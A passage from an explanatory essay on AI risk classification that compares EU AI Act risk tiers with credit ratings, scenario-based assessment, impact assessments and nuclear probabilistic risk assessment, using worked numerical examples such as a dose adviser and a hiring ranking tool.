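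Whether 2.3% is modest is debatable. According to Fitch's historical figures, as reported by Coval and colleagues, the probability of default within ten years is 0.19% for an AAA corporate bond and 3.74% for a BBB one. If investors recover half their money after a default, the expected losses are about 0.1% and 1.9%. A 2.3% loss is therefore closer to the expected loss on a BBB bond. But it followed one of the worst housing busts on record, and a rating based on expected loss also has to account for years when house prices hold up.

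### The same letter in different markets

*Credit ratings across asset classes*, by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund, used Moody's data to test whether a letter means the same thing for different kinds of debt. S&P and Moody's had told US authorities that it did. The journal Review of Finance summarises the results for A-rated debt between 1980 and 2010. The accuracy ratio in the last column covers all ratings and measures how well they ranked debt by default risk. It would be zero if Moody's had assigned letters at random.

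| Type of debt | A-rated debt that defaulted | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US municipal bonds (sample) | 0% | 0.44 |
| National governments | 0% | 0.36 |
| Corporate bonds | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial firms | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

Structured securities rated A defaulted about 53 times as often as corporate bonds with the same rating. Bad timing explains some of this, since banks issued many of the securities just before the crisis. But structured securities were still more prone to downgrades after controlling for issue date, size and maturity.

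Moody's made the opposite mistake with municipal bonds, the debt of American states, cities and other local bodies. It had long rated them only against each other, on a separate scale. In 2010 it moved about 70,000 of these ratings to its global scale. Moody's (2010) expected ratings for general state and local debt to rise by about two notches on average (a notch is one step, such as from A2 to A1). A city rated Baa1 would typically become A1. Moody's stressed that its opinion of the borrowers had not changed.

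Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, used this change to test what a label does when the risk stays the same. They compared local governments whose ratings Moody's had raised with others whose ratings it had left unchanged. S&P's ratings of the two groups did not diverge, which suggests that their finances did not diverge. Interest rates on the first group's new bonds fell by about 0.4 percentage points more, which saves $40,000 a year on a $10 million bond. These governments also borrowed more, and their employment rose by about 6% relative to the others.

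Researchers disagree about why investors responded. One explanation is that the new letters were more informative and made it cheaper to comply with rules based on ratings. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* objects that Moody's had discussed the change since 2002 and published the conversion method in advance. On this view, investors learned little new and reacted to the letters themselves.

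A common scale is still hard to achieve. Bond Case Briefs' *Muni Default History Poses a Ratings Riddle* (2015) cites S&P studies in which 0.42% of municipal bonds in the BBB range defaulted within ten years, compared with 0.87% of AAA corporate bonds. Very few companies are rated AAA, so a handful of defaults could account for the corporate figure.

### Jumps at the cut-points

Rules that refer to ratings can turn a small difference in risk into a large difference in cost. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank regulation, gave each band of ratings a weight. A bank had to hold capital, the money that absorbs its losses, equal to at least 8% of its weighted assets. The last column shows Fitch's default figures for corporate bonds, as reported by Coval and colleagues.

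| Rating | Weight | Capital for $100 million of corporate debt | Probability of default within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.6 million | 0.19% to 1.15% |
| A+ to A− | 50% | $4 million | 1.65% to 2.44% |
| BBB+ to BB− | 100% | $8 million | 3.13% to 18.46% |
| Below BB− | 150% | $12 million | 22.84% or more |

The capital requirement rises by 150% from AA− to A+, where the probability of default rises by less than half, but stays the same from BBB+ to BB−, where the probability of default rises almost sixfold. Coval and colleagues argue that low capital requirements gave banks a built-in demand for AAA securities, so structured securities with that rating could attract a lot of money by offering even a slightly higher return.

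The line between BBB− and BB+ separates investment-grade debt from the rest, and many insurers and funds face limits or extra costs for holding anything below it. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market*, found that insurers under tighter regulatory constraints were more likely to sell bonds downgraded below the line. Prices of the bonds most exposed to such sales dropped and later recovered, which suggests the prices had fallen further than the bonds' risk justified.

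A cutoff can also change how carefully people check cases on either side of it. American lenders commonly treated a credit score of 620 as a minimum for loans they planned to sell to investors. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) examines subprime loans for which borrowers had provided little proof of income. Loans just above 620 defaulted about 10–25% more often than those just below, although a higher score should mean less risk. The paper concludes that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they could easily sell the loan.

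Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute this explanation. They argue that lenders had adopted 620 as a rule of thumb for when to look more closely at an applicant, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. On both accounts, the cutoff led lenders to scrutinize borrowers just above it less than those just below it. Similarly, an AI provider may test a product less if it falls just outside the high-risk tier than if it falls just inside.

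### Who pays for the letter

Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings and can often choose among agencies. A borrower that collects several ratings and publishes only the best one is "shopping" for a rating. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, unbiased estimates with a typical error of one notch, the highest of the three will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argue in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that the problem is worse for complex securities, because the agencies' estimates differ more.

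*The Credit Rating Crisis* offers suggestive evidence of ratings shopping. CDO tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund doubt that shopping is the main problem, because governments' finances are also hard to assess but their ratings weren't inflated. They put more weight on the agencies' incentives, since ratings were most generous where the agencies earned the most. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance and 32% from corporate bonds.

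Griffin and Tang found that AAA tranches of CDOs would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its own model and standards. In a 2007 email, an analyst complained that a model missed half of a deal's risk and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Before the crisis, however, a committee of central bankers had judged the conflict of interest no worse in structured finance than elsewhere, reasoning that agencies needed to protect their reputations. Coval and colleagues point out that regulators and investors, like the agencies, failed to see how errors would grow.

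Medical device makers in the EU also choose and pay the outside body that assesses their product, so requiring a third party does not by itself remove the conflict of interest. Most providers of AI systems for uses on the Act's list classify and assess their own products, which gives them even more control over the result.

### What ratings do well

Within a single market, ratings rank companies well by default risk. S&P Global measures this with a Gini ratio, which would be 0% if letters were random and 100% if they perfectly separated defaulters from everyone else. For US companies over one year, the ratio was 86.2% in 2024 and has averaged 80.7% since 1981. According to S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025), 97 of the 130 rated companies that defaulted in 2024 had started the year in the lowest category. Spotting a company already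 in trouble is easier than telling AAA from A ten years ahead, but the letter still helps a lender decide whom to avoid this year.

Agencies also keep their labels up to date. S&P monitors the borrowers it rates, publishes its reasons, and issues an "outlook" on where an investment-grade rating may go over roughly the next two years. A risk tier that an AI provider assigned before launch often comes with none of these.

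A common scale saves investors work. Moody's said it recalibrated its municipal ratings largely because more investors were buying both municipal and other bonds and wanted to compare them. Few of these investors could have analysed thousands of school districts themselves.

### What regulators did

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, but the replacements didn't always measure risk more finely. Basel II's bands distinguished between a loan to an AAA company and one to a struggling restaurant chain. Under the standard rule that US bank regulators adopted in 2013, nearly all corporate debt has a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needs the same capital for either loan.

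Moody's still uses the same letters for structured finance as for other debt, but now adds "(sf)" to warn investors that these ratings may behave differently. Dodd-Frank pushed agencies to use their symbols consistently across markets, which Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund expect to be difficult.

Basel II had already given large banks the option of estimating default probabilities themselves. This removes the jumps between bands, but gives a bank a reason to prefer low estimates. For a typical corporate loan, lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the required capital by about a quarter. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets these standards, compared 32 large banks and found that differences in their estimates could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

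*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, found that German banks' models systematically underestimated defaults. The banks still charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights.

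### Where the analogy fails

Researchers could catch these errors because lenders notice defaults and record when they happen. Most harms from AI are much harder to count. A job applicant may never find out that a ranking tool wrongly rejected them, and a hospital may blame an overdose on the nurse rather than on the software that recommended the dose.

Many AI harms are also too rare to test for. To show with 95% confidence that a dose adviser injures fewer than one patient per 10,000 recommendations, a provider would need about 30,000 recommendations with no injuries, and someone would have to check the outcome of each recommendation. At 1,000 recommendations a year, that would take about 30 years, and the provider would replace the model many times before then.

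A bond also defaults for everyone who owns it. The owner's circumstances affect how much harm the default does, but hardly ever whether it happens. The user of an AI assistant affects both whether harm happens and how severe it is, so it is harder to summarize an assistant's risk in a single label than a bond's.

In other respects, the comparison makes AI tiers look worse than they are. Nobody divides AI systems into tranches, so a small error about one product does not become a 52-fold error about another. Investors also use ratings to decide how much to pay, which takes more precision than deciding whether a product needs logging and human oversight.

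Even a long record can mislead about the worst outcomes. Before 2007, S&P had almost three decades of nearly spotless data on AAA structured securities because a nationwide fall in house prices had not yet tested them. Developers who set thresholds for catastrophic AI harms have no comparable record, and a few years without a catastrophe after a model's release would be weak evidence that a threshold was set correctly.

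## Assessing risk scenario by scenario

Scenario-based assessment judges risk separately for each sequence of events that could lead from a use of the system to a harm. For example, a nurse asks an AI dosing tool about morphine for a patient with failing kidneys, the tool gives a dose suited to healthy kidneys, nobody notices, and the drug builds up until the patient stops breathing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. This approach needs a rule for combining the judgments only if someone later asks for a single label.

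### The method of Novelli and colleagues

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, proposed a detailed method of this kind for the AI Act. They object that the Act ties risk to broad areas of application and overlooks how the causes of harm interact. Their alternative adapts a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, and later research that extended it. The method breaks a risk into four determinants:

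- Hazard: the source of the harm, such as a storm or, in an AI system, biased training data.
- Exposure: what the hazard can reach, such as houses on a flood plain, a patient's health or an applicant's right to equal treatment.
- Vulnerability: what makes those people or things easier to harm, such as poverty, age or illness.
- Response: what already reduces the risk, such as a flood barrier, a data-quality rule or a human check.

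Each determinant consists of drivers, the factors that raise or lower it. An assessor lists the drivers and then examines how they interact. Some are independent and add to the total. Others compound, as when a model fits its training data too closely and that data is unrepresentative. Others cascade, as when nobody can see how a model works, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and therefore hard to manage. The assessor also considers outside risks, such as unclear liability law, and risks that regulation itself creates, such as losing the benefits of a banned system.

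The hazard and response drivers determine how likely the harm is, while the hazard, exposure and vulnerability drivers determine how severe it would be. A five-by-five risk matrix maps likelihood and severity to one of the Act's four risk levels, so the same system can be minimal-risk in one scenario and unacceptable in another.

### The proportionality test

Strict rules can also obstruct whatever good a system does. Novelli and colleagues therefore check the tier with a test adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. The tier must promote some value, and no alternative may do this equally well at less cost to other values. The last part of the test compares two competing values with a formula:

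weight = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy)

I is how strongly the tier interferes with the value the system serves, and C is how important it is to protect the competing value in this scenario. Wx and Wy are the importance of the two values in the abstract. I is 16 for a ban, 4 for high-risk duties, 2 for transparency duties and 1 for minimal risk. The researchers suggest that a tier is proportionate if the result is between 1 and 4.

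Their example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They assume it is banned, as a 2023 draft of the Act proposed. (The final Act bans such predictions only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits.) The software serves public safety, and the competing value is criminal culpability. With both abstract weights and C set at 4, a ban scores 16 × 4 ÷ (4 × 4) = 4, so they conclude the ban is appropriate.

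High-risk duties also pass the test, with a score of 1, so the formula doesn't settle whether to ban the software or regulate it. Changing C by one step changes which tiers pass.

| Importance of protecting culpability (C) | Ban | High-risk duties | Transparency duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The accepted range is also hard to justify. According to Novelli and colleagues, a result above 1 means the value the system serves outweighs the competing one, so a score of 4 would seem to count against a ban.

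They acknowledge that nobody can assign binding numbers to fundamental rights, but say that assessors can compare the values without numbers. Two of them helped develop a qualitative version in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example of a university that uses AI to allocate scholarships. If the university asks for students' consent and stores little data, it promotes privacy. If it drops consent, selecting by low income promotes social assistance and selecting by academic record promotes merit, but both reduce privacy. The comparison makes the conflict clear without false precision, but the university still has to decide which right matters more.

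### A language model and two of its uses

In 2023, the same group had already applied the 2024 method to a language model built for dialogue, with ChatGPT in mind. The hazards included the model's opacity, the size of its dataset and poor training data. Copyright and privacy were exposed to these hazards, and people's ethnicity, gender, wealth, age and education could make them more vulnerable. Measures to reduce the risk included human oversight, bias checks and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to keep attackers from extracting personal details.

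The example doesn't specify a user or a task, or give a likelihood, a severity or a tier. It is a useful list of things to check, but it describes the model in general, which a scenario is supposed to avoid. The method is more informative when applied to particular uses, as in these two invented cases.

| | Ranking warehouse applicants | Advising on morphine doses |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool marks down gaps in a career | The tool assumes healthy kidneys |
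| Exposure | Income and equal treatment | Life and health |
| Vulnerability | Applicants who took years off to care for a child | Patients whose kidneys clear the drug slowly |
| Response | A recruiter reads applications | A nurse checks the dose |
| Driver that changes the result | How many low-ranked applications the recruiter reads | How well the patient's kidneys work |
| Safeguard | Read a random sample of the rejected applications | Give no dose without a recent kidney test |

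Suppose a good applicant with a career gap has a 10% chance of being wrongly rejected if the recruiter reads all 300 applications, and a 30% chance if the recruiter rejects the 150 ranked lowest without reading them. If losing the job counts as a "serious" harm, the matrix rates the first scenario minimal-risk and the second high-risk. The scenarios differ only in how the recruiter responds to the ranking, so the safeguard should target that response. For example, the recruiter could read 30 of the bottom 150 at random. If 15 of the 150 are strong, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 97%, and finding one would show the recruiter that the ranking can't be trusted.

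The main driver of the dose adviser's risk is the patient's vulnerability. A dose that is safe for most patients can kill one whose kidneys are failing, even if the model, the question and the nurse are the same. An overall accuracy test could easily miss this. If 5% of patients have weak kidneys and the tool is wrong about all of them but right about everyone else, it still scores 95%. Having a second nurse check the dose wouldn't help much either, unless that nurse could see the kidney results. The tool should ask for those results and refer the nurse to a pharmacist if there are none.

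The matrix works badly for this case. Even a "major" harm counts as limited risk if its likelihood is below 20%, so a 19% chance of a fatal overdose would bring little more than transparency duties. A near-certain but negligible harm gets the same rating. For "serious" harms, the rating jumps from minimal to high at 20%, skipping limited, so a small change in the estimated likelihood can decide whether the high-risk duties apply. Novelli and colleagues accept that others might fill in some cells differently. A better matrix would help, but a hospital could add the kidney check without a matrix.

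### Impact assessments under Article 27

EU law will require some organisations to do similar work. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists what it must contain:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will be used
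- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

This overlaps with much of what the four determinants cover, and it gives the task to the deployer, who knows the context. The deployer must also update the information when it changes, which partly addresses the problem of outdated labels.

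The duty applies only to systems with a use on the Act's high-risk list, except those for critical infrastructure. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that ranks applicants for nursing jobs would need an assessment, but the retailer that ranks warehouse applicants with the same tool would not. The hospital's dose adviser is also outside Article 27, because it is high-risk as a regulated product and not as a listed use. Its manufacturer still has to manage foreseeable risks under other parts of the Act. Neither Article 27 nor the Act's risk management duty covers a system placed in too low a tier.

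Like the other duties for listed uses, Article 27 will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) lets deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. It also requires the AI Office to provide a questionnaire template that allows for this. The Commission planned guidelines with such a template for 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

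Cross-references save work when the two assessments overlap. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) agrees, but warns that some deployers may claim their data protection assessment covers everything. It says these assessments tend to focus on data security, while some harms come from automation or a system's design. For example, a ranking tool could store every CV securely and still reject most people with career gaps.

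Some organisations already carry out rights assessments. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), two privacy professionals who had done them named their method, and three others didn't specify one. Another had not done any assessments because the AI models at their workplace did not count as high-risk. One interviewee worried about "invading some other team's scope", which suggests that an organisation needs to decide who is responsible before anyone writes scenarios. For public bodies, ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases.

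### Scenarios for models and profiles for uses

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, though providers should also consider the software that others may build the model into. This scope suits a scenario in which a novice uses a model to make a pathogen, but it would normally exclude the retailer's unread applications.

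The code is voluntary. A developer can show in other ways that it meets its legal duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

In the United States, NIST's risk management framework provides for profiles that adapt its general advice to a particular use, such as hiring, but its best-known profile covers generative AI as a technology. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes how that profile addresses risks such as false statements, harmful content and weak security, through measures that include testing before release and disclosing incidents. A hospital could use the profile as a checklist, but it would have to identify for itself scenarios such as a patient with failing kidneys.

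Canada has gone further in tying a label to a use. Irigoyen and colleagues report that federal departments must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before launching a project that automates decisions about people. The answers determine which of four levels the project is assigned, and the government publishes the results. This is still a tier, but it applies only to that project in that department.

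### Who chooses the scenarios

Whoever chooses the scenarios can strongly influence the result. A retailer that assesses only the scenario in which a careful recruiter reads every application will find little risk. In one version of their proposal, Novelli and colleagues would have the Commission set the main drivers for each area and the abstract weights of the values, while national authorities assess particular cases. They also suggest that companies could use the method to contest a high-risk classification. A company doing so would choose the scenarios and have a reason to choose mild ones. They leave open which bodies should apply the method and with how much discretion.

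Critics could say that national authorities would reach different results for the same product, which would undermine uniform protection across the EU. Novelli and colleagues reply that an accurate assessment has to depend on context, and that the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice would keep control. Their reply is convincing where the circumstances differ, as between a supervised ward and an unattended nursing home, but less so where two authorities simply weigh privacy differently.

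Involving more people should make it harder to leave out an awkward scenario. One of the privacy professionals interviewed in 2026 recommended bringing in people with different perspectives to identify risks. For the ranking tool, these could include an applicant who has returned to work after a long break and may think of a risk the recruiter would miss.

### Scenarios nobody listed

No team can list every scenario for a general-purpose assistant. Just ten tasks, five kinds of user, four groups of affected people and three levels of human checking make 600 combinations. Ferrigno and colleagues suggest working in layers, from a broad area such as law enforcement down to specific uses such as facial recognition or evaluating evidence. This lets a team skip areas that clearly don't matter, but if the team leaves an area out of the top layer, it will also miss the specific uses within that area.

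Testing can find some of the rest. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks, based partly on the EU code, includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour. Another of the interviewed professionals said their organisation had one team attack its AI systems while another defended them. These methods are better at finding surprising behaviour in a model than surprising circumstances around it. Testers in an office may discover that the dose adviser ignores kidney function, but not that staff on the night shift share one login and sometimes open the wrong patient's record. The hospital needs to collect reports of near misses to learn that.

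### Whether two teams would agree

Novelli and colleagues illustrate their method with examples but don't test whether two teams would reach the same answer, or whether using it prevents harm. Irigoyen and colleagues, whose survey includes the method, find that approaches to AI risk assessment often remain theoretical or limited to one domain, without thorough testing across organisations. An earlier review, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023), found that existing frameworks mostly relied on assessors' subjective answers to questions or checklists.

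Teams using the scenario method are likely to disagree. Experienced car engineers gave the same hazard very different safety levels, even though they had an established standard and a fixed list of events. Teams using the scenario method must also choose the events, identify the drivers, judge how these interact and weigh competing rights. In the reoffending example, changing one of those weights by a single step was enough to rule a ban in or out.

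A consistency trial would not be hard to run. For *PASTA* (2026), a tool that checks AI documentation against several laws, three experts independently rated the same 324 pairs of document sections and legal articles, and the researchers measured how far they agreed. That tested legal compliance, a narrower question, but researchers could similarly give several hospital teams the same description of a dose adviser and compare the scenarios and safeguards they propose. If all the teams ask for a kidney test, it matters less whether they agree on calling the risk high or limited.

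### What it costs a small firm

Assessing scenarios takes more work than looking up a use on a list. If a firm examines 12 scenarios and each takes two people half a day, it spends 12 person-days before adding any safeguards. Ferrigno and colleagues warn that companies, especially smaller ones, may be unprepared to apply fundamental rights directly, because the rights are open to different interpretations and often conflict.

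Novelli and colleagues concede that the method could deter investment and the use of AI in the short run. They suggest that the Commission name the main drivers for each area, that software automate part of the work, and that a few companies try the method first. They expect lower costs in the long run because fewer systems would face rules stricter than their risk justifies, but they give no figures. Their prediction is plausible for a company that could avoid a six-figure compliance bill, though a shop manager who ranks 40 CVs with a chatbot has much less to save.

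Naming the drivers in advance is probably the most useful of these suggestions. A small employer may not think of career gaps but can easily check for them if a regulator puts them on a list. Automation could also reduce repetitive paperwork. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) proposes software that would reuse data protection assessments and guide the user from each possible consequence to the rights it might affect. The software would still depend on what the user tells it about how people work.

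Reusing assessments would save the most time. Article 27 lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in "similar cases", including one done by the provider. This makes sense for two wards with the same staff and procedures. But if a nursing home copies a hospital ward's assessment, it may count a pharmacist as a safeguard when it doesn't have one.

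## Measuring risk on a continuous scale

Continuous assessment expresses risk as a number or a distribution rather than a tier. A hospital might read that an AI dose adviser will injure an average of 0.3 patients a year, instead of reading that it is "high-risk". Nuclear regulators have used such figures since the 1970s, and several research groups published versions for AI in 2025 and 2026.

The usual figure is expected risk:

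expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, and s(E) is its severity. Suppose that in a year a dose adviser has a 20% chance of causing an injury of severity 1 and a 0.1% chance of causing a death of severity 1,000. Its expected risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.2. The death accounts for five-sixths of the total, although it is 200 times less likely than the injury.

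A numerical risk estimate depends on context as much as a tier does. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to keep AI risk estimates up to date, defines risk as expected harm over a stated period. It adds that risk isn't a fixed property of an AI model, because the same system can carry different risks for different users and in different settings. One average across all uses of a general-purpose assistant would be no more useful to the hospital than a single tier.

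### Choosing the event

Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to show how a probability can be ambiguous. A "40% chance of rain" may mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

The probability that an AI system causes harm depends on whether one counts a single use or a whole year, and one user or all of them. If each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of harming someone, independently of the others, and 10,000 users each have 300 conversations a year, the probability of at least one harm in a year is about 0.03% for a single user's conversations and about 95% for all users' conversations combined.

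| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given conversation causes harm | 0.0001% |
| A given user comes to harm within a year | 0.03% |
| At least one user comes to harm within a year | 95% |

All three figures are correct. A user would care most about the second and a regulator about the third, while the provider would probably prefer to advertise the first. Reporting "three expected harms a year among 10,000 users" is more informative than any one of them, because readers who know how often people use the chatbot can calculate all three from it.

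Some harms also build up in one person. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. No single post does measurable damage, so assessing each post separately would show almost no risk, even if a year of posts did serious harm.

### Finding a unit for severity

Risks can be added together only if they share a unit. Money can measure damage to property, but Gasiola and colleagues call it alien to rights such as freedom of expression. The European Commission likewise stated in its impact assessment for the AI Act that the effect on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

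Courts put a price on some violations. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a country outside the EU. That award settles what one claimant is owed, but it does not establish that 1,000 such transfers are exactly as bad as a fire that destroys €400,000 of property.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking severities instead. When a court decides that one right outweighs another in a particular case, it reveals part of an ordering, and enough decisions might show how much weight courts give each factor. Ranking seems closer to how lawyers reason about rights. But multiplying a rank by a probability makes no more sense than multiplying the scores in a risk matrix.

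### Three ways to combine them

Regulators who agree on the probability and severity of harm can still combine them differently. Expected risk gives both equal weight. A severity-first approach starts with the systems that could do grave harm and only then estimates how likely that harm is. A probability-first approach starts with the systems most likely to do any harm.

The table applies each approach to three products, with invented figures. The regulator looks more closely at a product if its expected risk is at least 10, its severity at least 1,000 or its probability at least 10%.

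| Product | Probability in a year | Severity | Expected risk | Approaches that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose adviser | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | Severity-first |
| Ranking tool | 20% | 100 | 20 | Expected risk, probability-first |
| Slogan writer | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Probability-first |

Each approach selects a different set of products. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act takes a severity-first approach, since it bans some practices regardless of how probable the harm is. This approach has a practical advantage for rights because its first step only requires ranking harms by severity, but it can miss moderate harms that affect large numbers of people.

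### How to report a risk of zero

Collecting little data is the simplest form of the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. Frequentists base probability on observed frequencies, so a harm that nobody has observed may have a probability of zero, and therefore an expected risk of zero, however severe it would be.

Consider two providers of dose advisers. One checks what happened after 100 recommendations, and the other checks 30,000.

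| | First provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries found | 0 in 100 | 3 in 30,000 |
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0.01% |
| Bayesian estimate | about 1% | about 0.013% |
| 95% upper limit | about 3% | about 0.026% |

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which is an assumption about the probability before seeing any data, and updates it as data arrive. The prior here is that every injury rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The upper limit is roughly the highest rate compatible with the data.

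Judged by observed frequency, the provider that collected little data appears to have the safer product. The other two measures reverse the order, so a regulator that asked for the upper limit would give providers a reason to collect more data. But an honest company with few customers would look dangerous until it had enough records, which seems acceptable for drug dosing but not for writing slogans. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

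Outsiders can rarely check a provider's figure, because they lack both the number of injuries and the number of recommendations to divide it by. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), public incident databases give only a lower bound on harm, and for most types of AI harm there are no public data on how much people use the systems.

### How nuclear engineers calculate risk

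Nuclear engineers face a similar shortage of data, because serious accidents are rare. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to be counted. The first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, an explainer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the method's two main diagrams. An event tree starts with something that disturbs the plant and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree traces one of those failures back to its possible causes.

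Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 a year. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The fault tree also includes a flood that disables both, with a probability of 0.001, which brings the total to about 0.0014. At the last branch of the event tree, the staff have a 30% chance of failing to restore power before the reactor core overheats. The frequency of this accident is therefore 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.3 = 0.000021 a year, or about once in 48,000 years. The flood accounts for about 70% of it, so adding a third generator that the same flood would disable would lower the frequency by less than 30%.

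Adding up the frequencies of all such sequences gives the core damage frequency. Further stages of the analysis estimate how much radioactivity would escape and how many people it would harm. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, analysts present the results as cumulative curves, which show how often accidents exceed each level of harm. Unlike an average, a curve distinguishes frequent small accidents from rare large ones. A plant that kills one person every 100 years and a plant that kills 1,000 people every 100,000 years both cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, but their curves are very different.

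The risk figure also depends on which event is chosen. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, put the average core damage frequency of US plants at about 5 in 100,000 a year. For the US fleet of roughly 100 reactors, that meant about a 0.5% chance of core damage in at least one reactor within a year, and 5% within ten years.

### How far to trust the figures

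Siu and colleagues wrote for the NRC, partly to answer critics who said after the 2011 Fukushima accident that PRAs underestimated how often accidents happen. Estimates based on the worldwide accident record ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), partly because some analysts counted Fukushima's three damaged reactors as three accidents and others counted them as one.

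The NRC replied that such averages treat all reactors as interchangeable. Operators of individual US plants had submitted estimates to it that ranged from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a 25-fold difference. This is a good argument, and it applies even more strongly to AI systems, whose uses vary more than reactors do. The US record doesn't settle the dispute either. One core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years gives an estimate of 3 in 10,000, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, which includes the PRA average.

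PRA results can be uncertain by a factor of about ten or more. In most of the full studies from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the 95th percentile was nearly ten times, or more than ten times, the 5th. Those ranges typically cover uncertainty about the numbers in the model, but not uncertainty about the model itself or accidents left out of it.

The method has nonetheless led regulators both to tighten and to relax rules. PRA findings prompted a 1988 US rule requiring plants to withstand a complete loss of alternating current power for a set time. They also led the NRC to relax combustible gas rules that would not have helped in the accidents that mattered most.

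### Adapting the method to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment relies on failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, but an AI model has no equivalent parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. The paper's method starts from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. Assessors record their assumptions and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. The bands avoid the false precision of exact figures, but they bring back some of the coarseness of tiers.

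Another approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends them because analysts can start with expert estimates and revise them as evidence arrives.

Neither approach is standard yet. For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods. This is a problem for developers that follow the EU's code of practice, which calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson and colleagues focus on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control and leave out algorithmic bias, so this line of research offers little yet to a retailer that wants to know how often its ranking tool rejects good applicants.

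### A ransomware model

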